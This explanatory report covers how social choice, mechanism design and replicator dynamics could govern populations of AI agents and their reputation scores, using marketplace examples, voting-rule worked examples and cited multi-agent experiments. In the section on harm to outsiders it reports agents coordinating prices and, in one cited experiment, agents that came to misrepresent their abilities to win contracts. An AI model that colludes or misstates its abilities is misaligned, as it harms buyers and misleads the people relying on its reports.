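# Social choice and mechanism design for governing populations of AI agents and their reputation scores

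## What is being governed, and the tools for governing it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks and interacts with people or other agents over many steps. When many agents work side by side, some behaviours spread because people copy the agents that show them or give those agents more work, while other behaviours die out. Social choice theory and mechanism design, two closely related fields on the border of economics and mathematics, study how a group can make collective decisions, such as which of these behaviours to encourage. Social choice theory studies rules for combining many people's preferences into one choice, and mechanism design studies rules that still work when participants report whatever serves their own interest. Both fields grew up around human elections, auctions and markets. The Marquis de Condorcet described the central puzzle of majority voting in the eighteenth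 century, and Kenneth Arrow began the modern theory of social choice in 1951.

Social choice and mechanism design fit AI only where there are many agents. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that designers can apply them to a system of separate agents in a way they cannot to a single large model. Separate agents can have different owners, goals and permissions, so there is something to vote on and someone to give incentives to. Hyland and colleagues also warn that institutions built with these tools bring familiar problems, including collusion, unequal representation and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

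### A marketplace where agents buy from strangers

x402 is a payment protocol that lets software pay for web services with no human at the checkout. An agent asks a server for something, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. The money moves as stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted about 66 million of these payments between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The sums are still small. The median payment was one cent, and the total came to $6.1 million.

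Anyone can offer a service on x402 and describe it however they like, so a buying agent needs a way to tell good sellers from bad ones. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs a search index for this purpose. According to Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, the index ranks services by how well they match the query and by a quality score. The score reflects how many different buyers paid for the service in the last 30 days, how many payments it processed, how recently someone used it, and how complete its description is. Coinbase recomputes the usage figures every six hours. A service that has had customers before but none in the last 30 days drops out of the results.

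Binance, a rival exchange, runs a similar index, the *B402 Bazaar*, with a different rule. A service with 1,000 payments from 3 wallets ranks below one with 500 payments from 200 wallets, and a service disappears from the results if more than half of its payments fail within 24 hours. So a seller with a few loyal customers and a shaky payment record might do fairly well in Coinbase's index and disappear from Binance's. The companies chose these rules themselves. Coinbase reserves the right to change its weights and shows buyers only the final order.

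Many of the sellers on x402 are ordinary web services, so this market is only partly a population of agents. Markets with agents on both sides are also appearing. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the exchange OKX launched one in June 2026, where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves. Ramesh's *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2026) adds that its agents build lasting reputations.

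### Planned and spontaneous agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody deliberately builds it, for example to run safe experiments, and spontaneous if it emerges as a side effect of many people adopting the technology. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A simulated market with play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. Agents that trade in existing markets with real money form a spontaneous and fully permeable economy.

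Their working assumption is that, unless something changes, the world is heading for the spontaneous and permeable kind. They attribute this to a coordination problem, since permeability depends on what everybody does together and no single company or government can set it. Their example of what can go wrong in a fast market with no barrier around it is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading programs are thought to have set off.

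A year later x402 looks much as they expected. A seller enters Coinbase's index after one successful payment through Coinbase's payment service, without registering separately, and the payments are in tokens that people can exchange for dollars. Coinbase planned the index, but nobody planned which agents would fill the market or how they would behave. Agent numbers are also growing elsewhere. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) cites a count of over 36,000 agents on the Agentverse platform's registry in early 2026, though registration is easy and is little evidence that an agent does any work. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents and their ratings, has had live contracts on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 (*AgentValve*, 2026).

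A population of agents will have rules even if nobody writes them. Large groups of agents have already organised themselves without being asked. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) therefore argue in *A Society of Researchers* that designers should provide the organisation explicitly.

### Agents, strategies, scores and stakeholders

A *population* is all the agents that share a platform, a market or a compute budget at a given time. A *strategy* is a way of behaving that people can copy, consisting of a model, its instructions and its policy. Two agents with different owners and accounts have the same strategy if they run the same model under the same instructions. Removing one agent achieves little if its owner can quickly start another with the same strategy.

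A *reputation score* is a public summary of an agent's past conduct that others use to make decisions. The score is attached to an agent, but strategies are what spread among agents, so a score can mislead when an agent's strategy changes. For example, if an owner swaps the model behind a well-rated account, the account keeps a score based on the old model's conduct.

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whom the agents affect and whose preferences may be counted. Stakeholders include users, who give agents tasks; operators, who run the agents and pay for the computing; and third parties, who feel the effects of agents they didn't hire. For example, someone whose inbox fills up with messages from other people's sales agents is a third party.

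### The governing loop

Governing such a population means going round a loop of four steps.

1. *Observe conduct.* The platform records what agents do: payments, failed tasks, complaints, the results of tests and audits.
2. *Compute scores.* A formula turns those records into a reputation score for each agent.
3. *Combine stakeholders' preferences.* Users, operators and third parties want different things from agents, and a voting rule or some other procedure turns their preferences into a single decision or ranking.
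4. *Change each strategy's share.* A *selection rule* turns the scores, votes or earnings into each strategy's share of the next population, and so of the work or compute.

Then the loop starts again, with a different population and with owners who have had time to adapt to the rule.

Even the scoring step is hard to get right. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) examines marketplaces where agents debug software, write patches and audit security. These agents can tune their behaviour to whatever the evaluation measures, and skill at one kind of task is poor evidence of skill at another. The checks behind a score range from a quick automated test to an expensive expert review, so equal scores can rest on very different evidence.

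The Coinbase and Binance indexes carry out steps one, two and four, but not step three. Payments partly serve as buyers' votes, but third parties buy nothing and so have no say. A payment also shows only that a buyer wanted the service at that price, not which alternatives the buyer would have liked better or worse. Coinbase tells sellers that its own staff also hand-pick some services to feature separately from the ranking.

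The selection rule can matter as much as the scores. Suppose three strategies have scores of 60, 30 and 10, and there are 1,000 tasks to hand out. A proportional rule gives them 600, 300 and 100 tasks. A rule that gives every task to the top scorer eliminates the other two strategies after one round.

When users choose agents for themselves, an agent's share of use can depend on when it enters the market. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing language models and came to prefer the ones that had answered them correctly. Qwen3 had the best benchmark score, and a share proportional to that score would have been 29% of the questions. It took 36% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it joined halfway through, and 58% against the same six rivals when it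 had been there from the start. Both shares are well above 29%, though with only ten simulated users, some of the difference between them may be luck.

### What it means for a strategy to survive

"Survival" can mean several things for an AI system. A strategy can survive by being *copied*, when its owner starts more agents that run it or competitors imitate it. It can also survive by being *funded*. For example, Asaria and colleagues run a research society of about ten thousand agents that awards compute to the proposals reviewers rank highest.

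An agent can also be *licensed*, meaning it has permission to do certain work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a design in which a "Reputation Manager" keeps reliability scores and uses them to decide which agents may take on high-value tasks for businesses. An agent with a low score would keep running but lose access to the best-paid work.

A strategy can also be *listed*, so that buyers can find it. The 30-day rule in Coinbase's index works at this level, as do the filters in Circle's *Agent Marketplace*, which remove sellers whose wallets fail a sanctions check and services that do not respond. Delisting is mild because the agent still exists, old customers can still reach it, and the platform can quickly reverse the decision. Copying is much harder to undo, because no single platform can recall a strategy once hundreds of owners run it.

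### Preferences, majorities and honest reports

Social choice theory takes the preferences as given and compares the rules for combining them. The raw material is the *preference profile*, the full list of every voter's ranking of the options. For two options X and Y, the *majority margin* of X over Y is the number of voters who prefer X to Y minus the number who prefer Y to X:

m(X, Y) = (voters who prefer X to Y) − (voters who prefer Y to X)

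If m(X, Y) is above zero, X wins a head-to-head majority vote against Y. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in such a vote. When one exists, it has an obvious claim to be the group's choice, because no majority prefers another option to it.

Mechanism design does not take preferences as given. It assumes that voters and raters know how the rule works and may report falsely if that gets them a better result. A rule is *incentive compatible* if nobody gains by reporting falsely.

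*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) compared current AI agent systems with older research on multi-agent systems, and marked mechanism design as rarely applied, social choice as not used, and reputation as absent. Marketplaces now rank sellers by their record, so the entry on reputation is out of date, but the entry on social choice still describes the Coinbase and Binance indexes well enough.

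### Fast, Careful and Cheap

This report uses a small invented example throughout. A platform must choose which of three strategies, Fast, Careful or Cheap, gets its work. Fast returns results quickly and checks little. Careful checks its work and asks before doing anything irreversible. Cheap uses a small model and costs the least to run. The 100 voters are divided into groups, and everyone in a group ranks the strategies the same way.

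| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | Fast | Careful | Cheap |
| Operators | 35 | Cheap | Fast | Careful |
| Third parties | 25 | Careful | Cheap | Fast |

Each group's ranking is perfectly consistent. The trouble starts when the platform compares the strategies two at a time.

| Comparison | In favour | Against | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
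| Fast over Careful | 75 (users and operators) | 25 | 50 |
| Careful over Cheap | 65 (users and third parties) | 35 | 30 |
| Cheap over Fast | 60 (operators and third parties) | 40 | 20 |

Fast beats Careful, Careful beats Cheap, and Cheap beats Fast, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whatever the platform picks, a majority of at least 60 voters would prefer one particular alternative. Such cycles, known as Condorcet's paradox, are uncommon in real elections, but a review of 265 elections found 25.

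A platform that repeats the governing loop can keep replacing its agents because of the cycle. Suppose Fast holds the work today and the platform lets voters compare it with one challenger each month. Cheap replaces Fast by 60 votes to 40, Careful then replaces Cheap by 65 to 35, and Fast returns by 75 to 25. No voter has changed their mind, but the platform has replaced its whole population three times and is back where it began. If it held only two votes, whoever set their order could make any of the three strategies win.

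The platform could instead count only first choices. Fast then wins with 40 votes, against 35 for Cheap and 25 for Careful. But Fast is the third parties' last choice. Suppose five of them rank Cheap first, although they prefer Careful. Fast and Cheap are now tied at 40. If a sixth third party does the same, Cheap wins, and that voter gets a second choice instead of a last one. Because that voter gains by reporting falsely, counting first choices is not incentive compatible.

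A profile can also be wrong without any dishonesty, particularly if agents vote on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each talked to an agent for about five minutes about what they like to read, and the agent then ranked ten books for them. Its ranking agreed with the person's own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Suppose the 100 voters here sent agents that were right about each comparison 61% of the time, with independent mistakes. The 60 real supporters of Cheap over Fast would produce about 37 votes for Cheap, and mistakes among the other 40 would add about 16. Cheap's expected lead over Fast would shrink from 20 votes to between 4 and 5, which chance could easily reverse. If it did, and the other two results held, Fast would appear to be a Condorcet winner, even though the voters' real preferences don't produce one.

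## What survives when agents are copied for what they earn

Selection by payoff is the default on a platform with no voting rule or formal selection rule. Owners keep the agents that make money and shut down the ones that lose it, and competitors copy whatever seems to work.

### Replicator dynamics

The standard model of this process is *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less:

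new share = old share × payoff ÷ average payoff

Suppose Fast and Careful each do half of a platform's work, leaving Cheap out for now. Fast earns 1.2 per task and Careful earns 0.8, so the average is 1.0. Fast's new share is 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.0, or 60%, and Careful's is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 40%. Because Fast now does more of the work, the average in the next step is 1.04. Fast's share rises to about 69% in that step and reaches 98% after ten steps.

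Suppose that each task Fast does also costs outsiders 0.6, perhaps in mistakes that someone else has to clear up. Counting that cost, Fast is worth 0.6 per task, less than Careful's 0.8. Fast's share still rises to 60% and then to 69%, because its payoff doesn't include the outsiders' losses. As Fast spreads, average earnings rise from 1.0 towards 1.2 while the average net value of a task falls from 0.7 towards 0.6, so anyone who looked only at earnings would wrongly think the platform was improving.

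If the platform charged Fast's owners the 0.6, Fast's share would fall from 50% to 43% in one step. But somebody would have to measure the harm and collect the charge.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that people copy strategies exactly. This example also keeps each strategy's payoff fixed, whereas real earnings usually depend on who else is in the market. Similar mathematics describes a form of continuous voting, with votes in place of earnings.

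### Paying for the wrong thing

Payoffs can also leave out something the buyer cares about. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

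In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another market wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and the average response shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Agents that worked through a problem step by step got more answers right but went bankrupt sooner. The surviving prompts had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

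The agents weren't cheating. They did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory from one round to the next.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, which removed two agents at random each round, to test whether the rewriting itself pushed prompts in some direction. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. So the rewriting, if anything, favoured accuracy, and the charge for tokens more than reversed that. Customers who checked the arithmetic would soon stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times in ten, but much of the work people give to agents is harder to check.

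### 512 users who copy their successful peers

Selection by payoff can even make the owners poorer. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

In a population split evenly between cooperators and defectors who meet at random, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2. One step of replicator dynamics cuts the cooperators' share from a half to a third. The average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.33 and keeps falling towards 1 as the cooperators disappear. Game theorists call this a *social dilemma*, because each player does better by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

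Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups by simulating 512 users, each with an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user gave the assistant either a "Collective" instruction, such as to be altruistic, or a "Selfish" one. The models described a strategy in plain language and turned it into a short program, and the programs, rather than the models, then played each other. Large groups therefore took little computation to simulate, and a developer could in principle read a strategy before deploying it.

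The programs played 20 rounds at a time in groups of 4 or 64. There were three games:

- In the *public goods* game, players keep one unit or put it into a pot, which the game doubles and shares equally among everyone.
- In the *collective risk* game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much.

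After each generation, every user compared results with one randomly chosen peer and might copy that peer's model and instruction. A user had a 50% chance of copying a peer who had done equally well, and the largest possible difference in payoff raised this only to 73%. Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total a group could reach and 100% at the best.

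| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction alone reached 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

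Part of the reason is that a player who puts one unit into the public pot gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to luck in how groups form. If half of all users were Collective, about one in 16 groups of 4 would consist entirely of Collective users. Those groups would do very well, which would give others a reason to copy them. A group of 64 would almost never be entirely Collective.

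The results depended on how sensitive users' imitation was to payoffs. When Willis and colleagues made it four times as sensitive, welfare in the large public goods groups fell from 4% to 1%. When they cut the sensitivity to a quarter of its original level, welfare rose to 19%.

The labels did not always predict the outcome, either. With strong imitation in the common pool game, the share of Collective users fell to 12% in groups of 4, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and they manage the resource well in small groups.

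The simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. Their assistants were anonymous, so none could build a good reputation by cooperating.

### Indirect reciprocity

A reputation can make cooperation profitable. *Indirect reciprocity* means helping someone because other people will hear of it and be more willing to help you later. Researchers usually study it with the donor game, in which one player can give up a payoff c to give another a larger benefit b. The two don't meet again, so any return must come from somebody else.

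The simplest reputation rule is *image scoring*. Helping raises a player's score, refusing lowers it, and players help anyone whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) state in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that this rule resists free riders when q × b > c, where q is the probability of knowing the other player's score, b is the benefit of receiving help, and c is the cost of giving it. If the benefit is twice the cost, players need to know the score more than half the time.

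Image scoring is vulnerable to players who help everybody. They earn as much as choosier players while everyone is cooperating, but if they become common, free riders can exploit them. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, found the same problem in a model of people mixed with artificial agents. Artificial agents that always cooperated encouraged people to defect, while agents that helped only those with good reputations supported cooperation. So refusing to help a free rider shouldn't damage a player's reputation. But an observer has to know whom the player refused to tell a fair refusal from a selfish one.

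Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such norms by themselves. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, in which the recipient got double whatever the donor gave up. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. The richest half then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model.

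Cooperation grew reliably with only one of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs and then crashed, and with GPT-4o it declined slightly in all five. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened by donating 40%, and one from the tenth opened by donating 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened with 20% and 6%.

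How much agents donated in the first generation seems to have mattered. Those donations averaged between 50% and 54% in Claude's successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's. Claude's agents hardly ever did this and ended up richer on average, while Gemini's did it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

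Vallinder and Hughes ran each model only five times, and they could not rule out that Claude tends to write more generous strategies whenever it rewrites one, with or without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added their version without money to check for this kind of drift.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that Vallinder and Hughes's game has a fixed length. In such a game, selfish players should defect in the last round, when they have no reputation left to protect, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds there were, which weakens the objection.

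GPT-4o has done better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation among 50 GPT-4o agents lasted through all 100 generations of copying and mutation. Those agents could repay each other directly, so GPT-4o's trouble in the donor game may have been more with reputation than with cooperation in general.

### CoopEval's four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other ways of making it in an agent's interest to cooperate. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points.

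The models played four social dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a partner who can keep all the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all, under these mechanisms:

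- *Repetition*. The same agents keep playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*. Agents get new partners every round and see each partner's recent games. A fuller version adds the games of the partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.
- *Mediation*. Agents can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
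- *Contracting*. Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each cooperator collects 2 from the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2, and cooperating is also better against a defector.

The agents themselves proposed the terms for mediation and contracting and chose among the proposals by approval voting, in which each agent votes for as many proposals as it likes.

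Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation between selfish players, provided that repetition and reputation games are likely enough to continue. In practice, their results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
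| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.321 | no figure |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | no figure |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation has no figure in the last column because its agents change partners every round. Replicator dynamics requires each model's earnings against every other model, and Tewolde and colleagues saw no sensible way to calculate those from these games. Nobody knows whether selection would have improved the results for reputation as it did for repetition.

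Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated fairly often, and the others outcompeted it. With a mechanism, agents earned more by cooperating well, and the models that handled the mechanisms badly, mainly GPT-4o and Qwen3, became less common.

CoopEval's version of replicator dynamics changes the population slowly. In the earlier example, its first step would raise Fast's share from 50% to 51%, not to 60%, but CoopEval ran it for 1,000 steps.

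High earnings at the start did not guarantee survival. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 earned the second most when all the models were equally common but the second least by the end, probably because the models it had been profiting from had become less common.

### Why more history made reputation worse

Average payoffs were lower with the fuller record in all four dilemmas, even though it should have helped by showing whom an agent refused to cooperate with. The biggest drop was in the trust game, from 8.0 to 6.6 on a scale where 4 means everyone defects and 10 means everyone cooperates. The overall gap between 0.321 and 0.227 is no bigger than the uncertainty around either number, so its exact size doesn't mean much. In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions of reputation worked better with two rounds of history than with three, although four rounds did no worse than three.

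Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter. A contract specifies the payoff of each action, but an agent given a history has to work out why a partner defected last time and what the partner will do next. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies 58% of the time under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

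The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. If models trust a blank record more than a good one, agents have little reason to build a good record, and an agent with a bad record would gain by returning under a new identity.

Vallinder and Hughes found, by contrast, that a longer history helped cooperation. When they cut the record from three rounds to one, Claude's cooperation grew less and Gemini's gains disappeared. However, their donors saw a single short chain of donations and had already written a strategy for interpreting it, often borrowed from successful agents, whereas CoopEval's agents got a branching record and no agreed way to interpret it. A shared norm may matter more here than the amount of information, though this is only my guess.

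Zhu and colleagues' own experiments fit that explanation. After each donation, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones, which gave other agents a judgement as well as the facts. This gossip improved cooperation across eight models, and a plain good-or-bad label did not fully replace it. Agents also learned to shun persistent defectors, and they could check dubious gossip against their own experience. In theory, this kind of cooperation can last if players care enough about the future. When a donation gives the recipient twice what the donor gives up, players must value a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

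Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, found that the norms of most model families were moving from image scoring towards norms that support more cooperation when reputations are public. Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about current models.

Tewolde cautions against generalizing the CoopEval ranking to whole families of mechanism, because the study tested only one or two implementations of each. Reputation might do better if agents could first agree on a norm, and mediation and contracting may have succeeded partly because of the vote on proposals. CoopEval also gave agents raw histories, whereas Coinbase's index reduces a seller's record to a position in a ranking.

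Reputation did very well in another game, the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. Its two versions averaged 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for contracting. Reputation may help agents coordinate but do little to stop them from free riding.

### Harm to outsiders and collusion

A CoopEval score near 1 means that the players did about as well as they could together, but the score doesn't measure how anyone else fared. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5. They score 0 if undercutting drives the price down to $2 and 1 if both charge $5, though buyers would prefer the $2 price. When the game was repeated, the sellers' average payoff was 3.08 with all the models equally common and 5.00 after selection, which is what they earn when both charge $5.

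The models in that game received abstract numbers, not prices, so they weren't conspiring against anyone. But if a platform gave real sellers the same mechanism and let earnings decide which of them stayed, it would select for sellers that are good at keeping prices high.

Collusion is in one way worse than ordinary harm to outsiders, because the harm is the source of the profit. Fast's mistakes are a side effect that its owners might fix if the fix were cheap, but the owners of price-fixing agents would have to give up that profit to stop the harm.

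There are early signs of both problems. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by Tian in which two competing agents used strategic guidance written by a language model to coordinate their prices. They also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

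Vallinder and Hughes end with the open question of how to get agents that cooperate when it benefits people but refuse to collude against them. Payoffs alone can't distinguish the two, because the prisoner's dilemma described earlier could represent two agents sharing a server fairly or two sellers fixing a price, with the same numbers. The difference is in the effect on people outside the game, which the payoffs don't include.

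## Voting on which strategies to keep

A vote can include people whom payoffs leave out. The platform asks stakeholders to rank the strategies, then uses the result to divide up the next round of work.

A platform can also treat test tasks as the voters, with each task's ballot ranking the strategies from best to worst score on that task. The votes are counted the same way, but these ballots measure performance rather than what stakeholders want. Harm to third parties affects the result only if somebody includes tasks that measure it.

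Either way, the platform needs a rule for combining the ballots. Simple majority voting produces a cycle in the example, and Kenneth Arrow proved that every other rule for combining rankings also has some flaw.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules can turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet. Applied to agent strategies, they are:

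- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible preference profile, however the voters happen to rank the strategies.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every voter prefers Careful to Cheap, the collective ranking puts Careful above Cheap.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no single voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
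- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of Fast and Cheap depends only on how each voter ranks Fast against Cheap. It doesn't matter where they put Careful.

Under the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters. With only two options, a majority vote meets them all. The theorem assumes that ballots are rankings. If voters grade each strategy instead, a rule can avoid this result, but the platform has to assume that one voter's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

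So every practical rule for rankings gives up at least one condition. Head-to-head majority voting gives up social ordering, and a platform whose owner decides gives up non-dictatorship. Unrestricted domain can be dropped if preferences are orderly enough. For example, if the strategies lie on a single scale from cheapest to most thorough, and each voter likes a strategy less the further it is from that voter's ideal point, majorities never form a cycle. The preferences of the three groups in the example don't fit any such scale.

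Most voting rules keep the other conditions and give up independence. This is a problem on a platform because the owners of strategies decide what to enter, and an owner may be able to reverse the order of two strategies by entering a third.

### Plurality and Borda

*Plurality*, the rule that made Fast the winner earlier, counts only first choices. The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, uses the whole ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

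| Strategy | From 40 users | From 35 operators | From 25 third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 35 | 0 | 115 |
| Cheap | 0 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

Fast wins again, with a Borda score of 115. A strategy's Borda score is also the total number of votes it gets in head-to-head comparisons, and Fast gets 75 against Careful and 40 against Cheap.

Now suppose the users lose faith in Careful and move it from second place to last. Cheap moves up to second place on 40 ballots, so its score rises from 95 to 135 and it overtakes Fast, even though nobody has changed how they rank Fast against Cheap.

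An owner can exploit this with *clones*, near-copies of a strategy entered as separate options. Say Careful's owner enters two copies, and every voter ranks them just below the original. With five options, a first-place ranking is now worth 4 points and a last-place ranking 0. Careful wins with 290 points to Fast's 265, although 75 of the 100 voters still prefer Fast to Careful.

The trick works because each new copy gives one extra point to every option that a voter ranks above it. All 100 voters rank Careful above its copies, but only 75 rank Fast above them, so each copy adds 100 points to Careful and 75 to Fast. The first copy ties the two at 190 points, and the second puts Careful ahead.

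Under plurality, copies usually hurt the original because they split its first-choice votes. If six of Fast's 40 voters preferred a copy of it, the original would drop to 34 votes and Cheap would win with 35. Cheap's owner would therefore have a reason to enter the copy.

### Condorcet methods and merged electorates

A *Condorcet method* is any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. These methods differ in how they handle cycles.

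- *Copeland's method* counts how many rivals each option beats. In the example each strategy beats one, so all three tie.
- *Ranked pairs* accepts the majorities one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts Fast over Careful (a margin of 50) and Careful over Cheap (30), then skips Cheap over Fast (20). Fast wins.
- *Kemeny's method* chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. The order Fast, Careful, Cheap agrees with 75 + 65 + 40 = 180 of the 300, more than any other.
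- *Schulze's method* compares chains of majorities and judges each chain by its weakest link. Fast reaches Cheap through Careful with a weakest margin of 30, while Cheap's direct win over Fast has a margin of only 20. Fast wins here too.

When two electorates with the same winner merge, these methods can produce a different winner. Suppose the platform has a second site with 50 voters. Thirty rank Fast first, Cheap second and Careful third, and the other 20 rank Cheap first, Fast second and Careful third. Fast is the Condorcet winner there, so it wins under ranked pairs, as it does at the first site. But in a joint vote Cheap beats Fast by 80 to 70 and Careful by 85 to 65. Cheap is therefore the Condorcet winner of the combined electorate and must win under ranked pairs.

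A rule is *population consistent* if, whenever two groups choose the same option separately, they also choose it together. Without this property, whoever draws the boundaries between groups of voters can influence the result. Plurality and Borda have it because they only add up points. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule for choosing winners has both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that, with three options, the conflict already appears among electorates of at most nine voters.

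Kemeny's method is an exception of sorts, because it satisfies strong versions of both properties when the output is a whole ranking instead of a winner (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*). The two sites, for example, agree on Fast as the winner but not on a whole ranking.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule can have both properties if it may return probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities over the options that no other option or mixture beats in expected majority margin. In symbols, the probabilities p must satisfy, for every option Y,

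p(A) × m(A, Y) + p(B) × m(B, Y) + … ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all the options and m is the majority margin. For the example the answer is 30% Fast, 20% Careful and 50% Cheap. An option's margin against itself is zero, which leaves two terms in each check:

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 20 = 0 |
| Careful | 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × (−30) = 0 |
| Cheap | 0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × 30 = 0 |

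No single strategy beats the lottery, and no mixture of strategies does either, because a mixture's margin against the lottery is an average of the single strategies' margins, which are all zero. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928, guarantees that an unbeaten lottery always exists, and a computer can find one efficiently.

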